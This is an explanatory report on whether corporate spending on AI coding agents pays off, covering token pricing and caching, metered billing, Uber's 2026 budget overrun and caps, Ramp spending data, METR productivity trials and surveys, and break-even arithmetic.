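# Does company spending on AI tools pay off? Rising productivity counts and unchanged profits

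## What companies buy, what they count, and how profit is reached

Companies that spend on AI tools are paying for software built on large language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Staff use it to write code, draft documents, answer customers and search records. Programming is the heaviest use and has the best data, so most research covers software teams. Many buyers report that each employee gets more done but profit has not changed, and people who look at the same figures disagree about what that means.

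Company spending on AI tools is separate from technology companies' much larger investment in data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will together put more than $500 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tokenomics*, an opinion piece from August. The money pays for the capacity to run AI models and sell the result. An insurer that buys coding tools owns none of that capacity and needs to know only whether the tools earn back their cost. Either the seller or the insurer may profit from the tools when the other does not.

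### Tokens and coding agents

Vendors charge for most business use of AI by the token, a unit of text that Lydia DePillis, in *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?*, puts at a few characters of English. They charge one rate for the tokens a model reads (input), a higher rate for the tokens it writes (output), and a far lower rate for input it has already processed and can reuse from a cache. For Anthropic's most capable generally available model, the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

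GitHub Copilot, the first widely adopted AI tool for programmers, completed lines of code as the programmer typed in 2022. A coding agent carries out a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, by searching the code, editing files, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) distinguish agents that a programmer supervises live from agents that work alone, sometimes on a remote machine, and return a finished proposal.

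Agents use many more tokens than chat does, and *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting their cost, explains why. After every step, the software adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again before the next step. If a session starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, the model reads *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In a session that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, the model reads 3.45 million tokens over 50 steps and 11.9 million over 100.

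Caching reduces this effect considerably. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, then at the Fable 5.2 prices the fifty-step session costs about $2.60 and the hundred-step session about $6.10, leaving aside any charge for storing text in the cache. Without a cache, the shorter session would cost more than $28. Anthropic's cost guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, says the cache expires after five minutes by default for customers who connect through per-token accounts. After a longer pause, the model has to reread everything at full price, so a single message at the end of the hundred-step session costs about $1.75 instead of four cents.

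### From a price per seat to a meter

Companies used to buy most of these tools like other office software, at a fixed price per user, or seat. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes the old corporate terms, $40 or $200 per user per month, and argues that they worked only while most people used a small fraction of what their subscription included. Scripts and agents can use far more than a person typing questions. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company behind Copilot, gave much the same reason for changing its own terms. It said that a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost.

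A Copilot Business seat still costs $19 a month, but since June 2026 that price has included $19 of credits that pay for tokens. When a company's shared pool of credits runs out, its administrators either allow further use at published rates or stop it. On Anthropic's new Enterprise plans, according to *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access, and Anthropic charges separately for every token. Anthropic bills customers who buy through its sales team monthly for past usage, and those on older fixed seats switch to usage-based billing when they renew. OpenAI publishes dollar rates per million tokens for token-based Enterprise agreements.

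Smaller firms can still pay a fixed price per user instead of paying by usage. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists a Premium seat at $100 per user per month, billed annually. OpenAI has also partly reversed one move towards usage pricing. It introduced pay-as-you-go seats for its coding agent in April 2026 and closed them to new Business customers in June, according to an update to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). DePillis reports that payment by the token is the norm for organisations with more than a few hundred users. Elisity, a cybersecurity company with a flat-rate subscription for 150 people, told her that its spending would quadruple if it paid by the token.

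Metering has also spread beyond programming. *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (Frontier, 2026) reports that since 1 December, new Microsoft 365 Copilot Business licences that companies buy through Microsoft's partners have come with usage-based billing switched on. The effect on an office team is probably smaller, since one debugging session can consume more than a day of chat does, according to Anthropic's cost guide.

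With a fixed price per seat, a finance department knew the year's cost when it signed, but with metered pricing the cost depends on what staff do each day. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. The guide attributes unexpectedly high bills mostly to long sessions that nobody cleared and to an expensive model left as the default. Teams of agents that first draw up plans use about seven times the tokens of a standard session. A vague request such as "improve this codebase" causes the tool to scan broadly. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) also found that for some tasks a more careful specification cuts token use substantially.

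Staff do not control all of the cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same problems, and the most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. Cost also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that cost per merged feature varied by a factor of about 2.5 between harnesses when the feature, the model and the review standard were held constant.

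A company's AI bill can rise even as token prices fall, because it may use more tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in September, from data held by the payments company Ramp, that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from a peak of $1.15 in March. At that price a company can use about 70% more tokens before its bill rises. Many have used more than that. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that spending rose as prices fell. The mid-2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average cost of $6 per developer per day, less than half the present figure. Some of the growth was deliberate, with executives urging staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice nicknamed tokenmaxxing. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Companies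 can now cap spending for the whole organisation or for one person, but reaching a cap stops someone's work.

### The chain from tokens to profit

Suppose an engineer at a company that sells appointment software to dentists asks an agent to build a feature that lets patients move an appointment by text message. The agent uses tokens and writes code. The engineer saves the work as commits, which are recorded and reversible changes, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared codebase. Colleagues review the proposal and merge it. Later, the company packages this and other merged changes into a release, a version that customers can use. Some dentists switch the feature on, and a few may sign up or renew because of it. That brings in revenue, and what is left after costs is profit.

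| Link | Who can measure it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The vendor and the buyer's administrators | During the session; the invoice comes monthly |
| Code (lines, commits) | Engineering managers and the vendor's dashboard | Within a day |
| Pull requests | Engineering managers and the vendor's dashboard | Within a day of the merge |
| Releases | The product team; outsiders too, for public projects | Days to months, depending on the release schedule |
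| Use by customers | The company, if its product records use; outsiders see only downloads and ratings | Weeks to months |
| Revenue | The finance department | Monthly or quarterly; many customers renew once a year |
| Profit | The finance department, for the company as a whole | Quarterly or yearly |

The quick measures are at the top of the table, and vendors supply many of them. According to Anthropic's guide, the Claude Code dashboard counts a merged pull request as assisted if at least one of its lines came from the tool. It identifies those lines by comparing the merged code with the tool's output in sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after, and it leaves out lines that a developer has substantially rewritten. A separate tally covers every line that users accepted, including lines they deleted later. Anthropic calls the figures for merged work deliberately conservative,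 which is fair as a description of how they count code from the tool. It also suggests using them to "demonstrate ROI", although none of them measures customers or sales.

The figures lower in the table are more closely tied to money but harder to trace to a cause. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, an analysis by an AI news site, notes that a company can measure revenue, margin and customer satisfaction but can't causally link them to AI. Attribution means working out how much of a result came from a particular expense. The delay before a return can appear in the income statement makes this harder, and The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* gives that delay as the reason for the uncertainty.

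A productivity gain at one step of work may not carry over to the next. Pass-through is the share that does, and Demirer and colleagues found it to be low between writing code and releasing software. They caution that their data exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, and that their estimates may not hold outside programming. Other office work lacks most of these steps. Lawyers and analysts don't commit code or release software, so managers rely on emails, meetings and tickets instead. In a Deloitte survey cited by The Decoder, 60% of executives used such indicators to measure productivity.

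Lines, commits, pull requests and tickets are all activity counts, which measure how much work was done but not what it was worth. The dental software company might merge three pull requests in a day. The first adds the text-message feature, which might win customers. The second is a refactor, which rewrites the tangled code that finds free appointments, but the program still finds the same appointments as before. No dentist will notice it, though it might make next year's changes cheaper. The third is a documentation change that corrects the instructions for connecting a calendar, which might save a few support calls. The activity count is three, and it would be the same if all three pull requests were corrections to the instructions.

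This matters more once AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. If an agent can do a refactor in minutes, engineers may reasonably do many more refactors. Economists call it task substitution when people shift working time towards tasks that have become quicker. This can double a team's count of completed tasks without the team delivering features any faster.

### Profit, productivity and return

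A company's profit follows from simple arithmetic:

profit = revenue − payroll − AI bill − other costs

Activity counts are not part of the profit calculation. Suppose the dental software company has 200 staff, 100 of them engineers. It takes in $50 million a year, pays $30 million in salaries and benefits, and spends $15 million on everything else, which leaves $5 million. It then buys coding agents at $250 per engineer per month, or $300,000 a year. If merged pull requests double and nothing else changes, profit falls to $4.7 million. To make up the difference, the extra work has to raise revenue or reduce other costs. It can bring in sales or support a higher price. It can also reduce payroll, including by making planned hires unnecessary, or reduce other spending. DePillis reports that companies have cut software licences and outside services such as web development and copywriting to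 pay for AI. If an engineer saves five hours a week on the same salary, revenue and costs stay the same until those hours go into work that changes them.

The right comparison is with what profit would have been without the spending, and last year's profit can be a poor estimate of that. If a competitor was about to take $1 million of sales with a better product, and the AI agents helped the company keep pace, the spending has paid off even though profit stayed flat.

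Labour productivity is the value of output per hour worked or per employee. Many companies approximate it with revenue per employee, which can rise while profit falls. If the new feature brings in $200,000 at no further cost, revenue per employee rises from $250,000 to $251,000, but profit is still $100,000 lower than before the company bought the tools. Elisity avoids this problem with a measure it calls "bionic head count". It divides AI spending by the average cost of an employee, adds the result to the number of staff, and divides revenue by the total. The dental company's $300,000 of AI spending equals two employees at $150,000 each, so its revenue per human or virtual worker falls to about $248,500, in line with the fall in profit.

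Return on investment is the gain that spending caused, minus its cost, divided by its cost. If a company spends $300,000 on AI tools and they bring in $200,000 from new sales, the return is −33%. If half of that gain would have come anyway, the tools caused only $100,000 of it and the return is −67%. Invoices show the exact cost, so nearly all the disagreement is about the gain, particularly how much of it the spending caused.

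### Separating cause from coincidence

Two study designs can estimate the effect of a tool. In a randomised trial, a company might give agents to half of its 100 engineers, chosen at random. Easier projects, a new manager or a summer lull then affect both halves equally, apart from chance, so the difference in results estimates the tool's effect. In three such field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, engineers with an early AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The other design, which economists call difference in differences, compares changes over time in two groups without random assignment. If teams that adopted agents go from 10 releases a quarter to 14, while similar teams without them go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is two releases. The estimate holds only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, which may not be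 true if engineers take up agents at the start of busy projects.

Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and ran the same test on coding tools that use no AI. They took the control developers from the same calendar week one year earlier, since many people who looked like non-users in the same week were probably using AI privately. This reduces the problem of hidden AI use, but anything else that changed on GitHub within the year could also affect the comparison. Randomised trials now have a selection problem. The Decoder reports that the research group METR found developers who gain most from AI are unlikely to volunteer to work without it, so the control group has too many people who would have used it less.

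Both designs need many separate cases and a result that arrives soon. The dental software company has 100 engineers whose pull requests a researcher can compare within weeks, but only one profit figure a year. One randomised study that The Decoder describes covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies, and its main findings concerned hours spent on email and work outside office hours. A researcher running a trial on profit would need many companies and would have to persuade half of them to go without the tools for a year or more.

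## The case that the spending has not been shown to pay

Executives have to approve more AI spending without such a trial, and some say they can't yet see what the money buys. The best-known example is Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company. Its engineers adopted coding agents quickly, and several of its leaders have publicly discussed the cost.

### Uber's year with coding agents

Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI tools as much as possible, particularly Claude Code, and ranked them by usage on internal leaderboards. Quartz, citing Forbes, reports that the share of engineers using Claude Code rose from about a third in February 2026 to 84% in March. According to Uber's first-quarter figures, 95% of its engineers used some AI coding tool each month. Most engineers' usage cost $150 to $250 a month, but the heaviest users' cost $500 to $2,000. Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology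 officer, spent $1,200 on tokens in two hours during a demonstration.

In April Naga told The Information that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year and that he was "back to the drawing board". Reports differ on which budget this was. The Information described it as the whole AI budget, Quartz as the Claude Code budget, and *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) as the budget for AI coding tools. In early May the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that autonomous agents were producing about 10% of the company's committed code. According to Quartz, he also said that Uber was slowing its hiring to offset its AI spending.

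Later that month Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, made the remark that sceptics quote most. In the full transcript of Masters of Scale's *Uber’s swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*, he began with the kind of statistic that companies like to announce, that AI produced 25% of code commits in a quarter. He then described asking senior engineering leaders how many rejected projects had made it onto the list because of that gain. "That link is not there yet," he said. More might be reaching users "implicitly", but he found it very hard to get from such a statistic to 25% more useful consumer features. The 25% was an illustration, and Uber had not measured a shortfall against it.

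Macdonald's question is a good test of productivity. A large software company has more ideas than engineers, so it ranks its projects and builds from the top until it runs out of staff. If agents had made Uber's engineers much more productive, the company would have got further down the list and built projects that would otherwise have missed the cut. Macdonald had no clear answer on whether that had happened. He said AI can feel free to an engineer who never sees the invoice, but "somebody's paying the bill". Uber would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against headcount, he said, and that trade was harder to justify without a direct link to useful features.

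On 2 June an Uber spokesperson confirmed a limit on that bill. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that each employee has a separate limit of $1,500 a month on tokens for each AI coding tool. Employees can go over the cap with permission, according to The American Bazaar. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) presents the cap as following Macdonald's comments, but Uber said it had brought in the limits over recent months, so some may be older than the interview. Most engineers would not be affected by a $1,500 limit, though Naga's demonstration would have used 80% of a month's allowance.

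Uber also made each request cheaper. In August, Naga said that "we're coming to the end of the so-called tokenmaxxing era" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). He said that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen, but he did not say whether total use had gone up or down. Three weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending had held steady since April. For the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen nearly 34% from its April peak.

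Uber saved the money through ordinary engineering. It sends small tasks to cheaper models, caps interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, and shows engineers the running cost of a session as they work. It also extended the lifetime of its prompt cache from five minutes to an hour, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes.

Even with steady spending since April, Uber is far over its original plan. Spending rose over the first four months, so April's rate was probably at least the average for those months. If the company used up a year's budget by the end of April and keeps spending at April's rate through December, it will have spent at least three times the budget, provided both figures cover the same tools. Meanwhile, agents had come to account for more than 70% of the code changes submitted at Uber. Mills's account includes no figures on features, customers or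 revenue, so Macdonald's question from May remained open.

Uber's profit did rise during this period. Third-quarter operating income was $1.4 billion, up 30% on a year earlier, while revenue rose 10% and trips rose 16%, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. The summary does not mention coding agents. A rise in profit is as hard to trace to the tools as a flat result would be.

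### The cutbacks of mid-2026

Other companies tightened their rules at about the same time. Amazon and Meta dropped their usage leaderboards, Landymore reports. Microsoft cancelled most of its direct Claude Code licences and moved engineers to a GitHub Copilot tool, according to a Verge report that Angelo cites. Microsoft owns GitHub, so this may reflect a preference for its own product more than doubt about coding agents.

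Consultants heard similar complaints from their clients. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain says that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gives the example of $200 per developer per month across 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month, which no general manager had planned for. Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating agency Moody's says that AI makes it very easy to create something nobody needs. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, claimed that American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value. Palantir sells AI software, so Karp has a larger commercial interest in the question than Gusdorf.

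Many buyers also decided they didn't need the best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable and expensive model, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by September some firms had set company-wide defaults that steered staff away from the most expensive models.

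Companies did adopt policies to cut back on AI spending, but across Ramp's customers these slowed the growth in spending without reversing it. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that customers' AI spending reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September. The most expensive models accounted for 69.5% of October's spending, a slightly larger share than in September. Kharazian had described businesses as hitting their limit in August. In *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026), he attributes declines in spending more to price cuts than to firms switching to lightweight models.

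### How much companies spend per employee

Press reports in the summer said that the companies keenest on AI were spending about $7,500 per employee per month. The figure comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published in June, and describes the top 1% of firms among Ramp's customers. Ramp sells corporate cards, bill payment and expense software, and its figures are based on payments that more than 70,000 American businesses make through it. It also sells a product for managing token spending, so it gains when customers worry about their AI bills. But it has an interest in encouraging AI use too, since its head of product has published advice on getting a whole company to use AI. Payment data are harder to exaggerate than survey answers.

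| Ramp's report | Top 1% of firms, per employee per month | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| August 2026 | $7,400, later revised to $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 |
| November 2026 | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

Spending per employee in the top 1% varies a lot from month to month. It fell 9.7% in August, when many engineers take holidays, and by October was about 40% above its August level. In November, spending per employee fell in all three groups, which Kharazian suggests may reflect the Thanksgiving holiday. Ramp warns that the top 1% is a small group and that late transactions can change the estimate.

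The top 1% is also an unusual group, which Kharazian describes as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. TechInformed notes that the measure includes rented computing on graphics chips as well as subscriptions, coding agents and tokens. Some of these companies probably use the tokens and chips to run AI products they sell, which makes that spending closer to a production cost than to spending on staff tools. The $10,200 figure is therefore not a reliable forecast of an insurer's bill.

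In a March survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reported in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives what their firms spent on AI, including hardware, training and IT support. The average, weighted toward larger firms, was $1,358 per employee for 2025 and a planned $2,068 for 2026. A few heavy spenders pull that average up, even after the researchers limited the effect of the most extreme answers. More than half of the firms planned to spend $200 or less per employee in the year, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. Ramp's median of $16.32 a month comes to $196 a year, so two very different sources give similar figures for the typical firm.

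The typical firm therefore has little to worry about yet. At $200 per employee, the tools pay for themselves if they save each person a few hours a year and the company puts those hours to use. The dispute over returns matters most for the minority of firms that spend heavily on coding agents. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. The doubts may apply less there, because a support manager can compare the cost of a conversation that a chatbot resolves with the cost of having staff handle it, while Macdonald had no such price for a feature.

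### Who has to prove what

Sceptics argue that companies should have to show that spending on AI tools pays off, because they know exactly what they spend but have little more than activity counts to measure what they get in return. Sceptics can accept that coding agents are useful and still make this argument. An executive who wanted the same sum for a warehouse would have to say what the warehouse would earn, and sceptics want AI spending to be justified in the same way.

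Macdonald's comparison with headcount strengthens the point, because money spent on tokens could have paid for engineers. The comparison is also open to the objection that companies hire engineers without being able to trace revenue to each one. A sceptic can answer that managers have years of experience with what five more people add to a team, but very little with what the same money spent on tokens adds.

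The budget overrun is the weakest part of the case. Willison (2026) points out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. A planner in late 2025 would probably have seen part of that rise, though, and Uber was itself urging staff to use AI tools more. Even so, an overrun shows only that the forecast was wrong, and the spending could still pay off very well.

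News coverage has also read more into "that link is not there yet" than Macdonald said. McLaughlin's story in The Information was headlined *Uber COO Says AI Lacks ROI*, and Quartz wrote that Macdonald had concluded that more tokens were not producing a matching rise in useful features. In the interview, he said that more might be getting shipped and that the link might become clearer over the coming quarters and years. To report a return of zero, Uber would have needed to count its useful features and estimate how many it would have built without the tools. With 95% of its engineers using AI, it had hardly any non-users to compare them with.

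A lack of evidence can count against a claim if the effect would be hard to miss. If agents had helped Uber build 25% more features that customers wanted, its chief operating officer would probably have known without a formal study. But most of the engineers had been using Claude Code for only two or three months when he spoke, and a large feature can take longer than that to build and launch. The same answer after a year or two of heavy use would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

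The more a company spends on AI tools, the more proof it should ask for. Willison assumes that an engineer uses two tools up to Uber's cap. That comes to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. He reads the cap as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber, but staff can exceed it with permission, so it shows only where managers want to start asking questions. An engineer who spends a typical $250 a month costs Uber less than 1% on top of pay. If pay is a fair measure of what an engineer's work is worth, a 1% gain covers that bill, and no company could detect so small a gain in its accounts. At the cap the gain has to reach 11%, and a company should be able to find some sign of that in what it ships.

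## The case that the spending pays and should not be rationed

Two tools at Uber's cap cost $36,000 a year, which an 11% gain would cover. Supporters of the spending think that gain is easy to reach. Many engineers say that AI has doubled what they can do, and if they are right, the tools pay for themselves several times over even at the cap. Whether Willison's comparison with pay holds depends on what counts as a gain.

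### The break-even gain

Willison's calculation works only if "more valuable" means that the company earns or saves at least $36,000 a year more than it would have without the tools. If an engineer's work is worth *V* dollars a year and the tools cost *A* dollars, the tools break even when the value of the work rises by the fraction *A*/*V*. Willison in effect uses pay for *V*. Companies generally hope to get more from an engineer than they pay, which lowers the percentage gain needed. If the work is worth $495,000, a gain of about 7% covers the cost of the tools.

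Shore (2026), who advises software teams, sets a stricter test in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*. Shore defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent. A company that spends 11% more on an engineer must therefore get 11% more value from that engineer to keep productivity the same, whatever the work was worth before.

The gain has to be measured across the whole job. An engineer who writes code 30% faster but spends half the week on meetings, design and review does the whole job only about 13% faster. The table shows how much time an engineer has to save in a 40-hour week to cover the cost of the tools, assuming that pay reflects the value of the work and that the saved hours go to equally useful work.

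| AI spending per engineer | Time to save per week at $330,000 a year | Time to save per week at $150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $250 a month, the top of Anthropic's typical range | 22 minutes | 47 minutes |
| $1,500 a month, one tool at Uber's cap | 2.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| $3,000 a month, two tools at Uber's cap | 3.9 hours | 7.7 hours |

Tokens cost the same wherever an engineer works, so companies that pay less need a larger productivity gain to break even. The dental software company, whose average employee costs $150,000, would need to gain nearly a full day of work a week from each engineer to justify spending up to Uber's cap.

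### What METR measured

The research group METR has run two randomised trials of how much time AI tools save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial from early 2025, which involved 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces.

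Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39%. In screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, checking the output and waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time, so counting lines of code would have shown a large improvement.

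The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, so they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools companies buy now. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, which left the AI less to add. One small trial is also not conclusive, even for early 2025. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, allowed for the usual variation between studies of the same question and put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79%.

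METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no gain.

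METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only the nine, the researchers measure a saving of 10%, but the saving on all ten is 52%.

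METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so their time records were unreliable. A participant in the early-2025 trial had held back tasks too, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR's reasoning is sound for time saved, which may not equal pay saved. If a task would take 20 hours without AI and nobody would have done it that way, the company has not saved 20 hours of pay. METR also notes that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits how far off the result can be.

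Even the smaller estimate of time saved would cover an ordinary token bill. If coding takes half of an engineer's week, a 4% saving is 48 minutes a week, enough to pay for $250 of tokens a month at either salary in the table. An 18% saving is 3.6 hours, slightly less than an engineer on $330,000 would need to save to cover spending at Uber's cap. Both estimates come from the middle of wide intervals. At the unfavourable end, the engineer loses almost two hours a week and the company still pays for the tokens.

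Trials that time one task after another may also miss what people gain by running several agents at once. Amy Deng's analysis for METR (2026) covered 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work, and Deng compared that with the time staff had spent. By that comparison, staff did the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast, and the person with the largest saving kept more than two main agents running on average. Deng treats the figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain, partly because staff chose which tasks to give the agent.

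### What workers say they gain

Surveys produce much larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was 3x for speed. For value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR asked the question. METR expected the figure for value to be lower than the one for speed, since people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before.

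If those answers are right, a 1.4-fold gain on $330,000 of work is worth $132,000 a year, nearly four times the cost of two tools at Uber's cap. Respondents also thought the gain was growing, from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

The trial in early 2025 gives a reason to discount these answers. Someone who produces 1.4 times as much does the same work in 29% less time. If the respondents overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points, as the trial's 16 developers did, they actually took 10% longer. A claimed doubling would shrink to a gain of about 12%, which only just pays for two tools at Uber's cap. This correction is crude because it comes from a few people using older tools, and the error may have changed as the tools improved. Still, a median answer of 1.4 to 2 is too close to the known error to settle the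 question.

METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its staff, who know the trial results, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

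Workers' enthusiasm is another argument for the tools. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of salary for a month to keep access. METR considers this weak evidence, because employees don't usually receive the extra value they produce and nobody actually had to give up the money. Macdonald pointed out that employees also don't pay for the tokens. In the early-2025 trial, some developers found that work took less effort with AI, and many kept using it although it had slowed them down on average. A more pleasant job benefits an employer if people stay longer or accept less pay, but that benefit is separate from higher output.

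### What the heaviest users get

AI companies use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone, which makes them an early test of what heavy use can achieve. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what that implies for research. Kwa used a standard economic formula in which output depends on code and on everything else, and extra code alone brings diminishing returns:

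gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers spend half their time coding, eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa found that the result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

The estimate changes much more if the new code is worth less than the old. Working from METR's early-2025 trial, Kwa considered the case where AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. Adjusted for that, the increase in code is only 4.4-fold, and in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa also considers that researchers may write barely useful code, or write code because it has become fun. Output counts can also rise because management orders it, as at a company that told its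 developers to double their output with AI and got twice as many pull requests. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is still about 2.5 times, though some METR colleagues disagree.

METR has since looked at results instead of code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks), and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

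This is some of the best evidence that heavy use can speed up work that matters to a company, but it is poor evidence about the return to an ordinary buyer. Anthropic sells the tokens, so its own use costs it less than the list price, and the models it improves are the product it sells. An insurer that doubled the pace of its software work might sell no more policies than before.

### Whether the next dollar pays

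A company can earn a good return on its AI spending overall and still lose money on the last part of it. A spending cap depends on the return on that last part, and there is some evidence that returns fall quickly. In July, METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, partly from interviews with two regular contributors, that each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 of human labour. Agents' improvements cost less than that at first, but then the agents ran out of improvements they could find. Beyond a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model, people could make further improvements for less money.

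People had already optimised the speedrun heavily, and METR tested agents working alone, so an engineer working with an agent might get further. Most of the cost was for running experiments on rented chips, not for tokens.

Companies also have to decide whether to pay for the best model. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

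*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 before a US export-control directive withdrew it for 19 days in June 2026. Most of them switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. They opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the ban.

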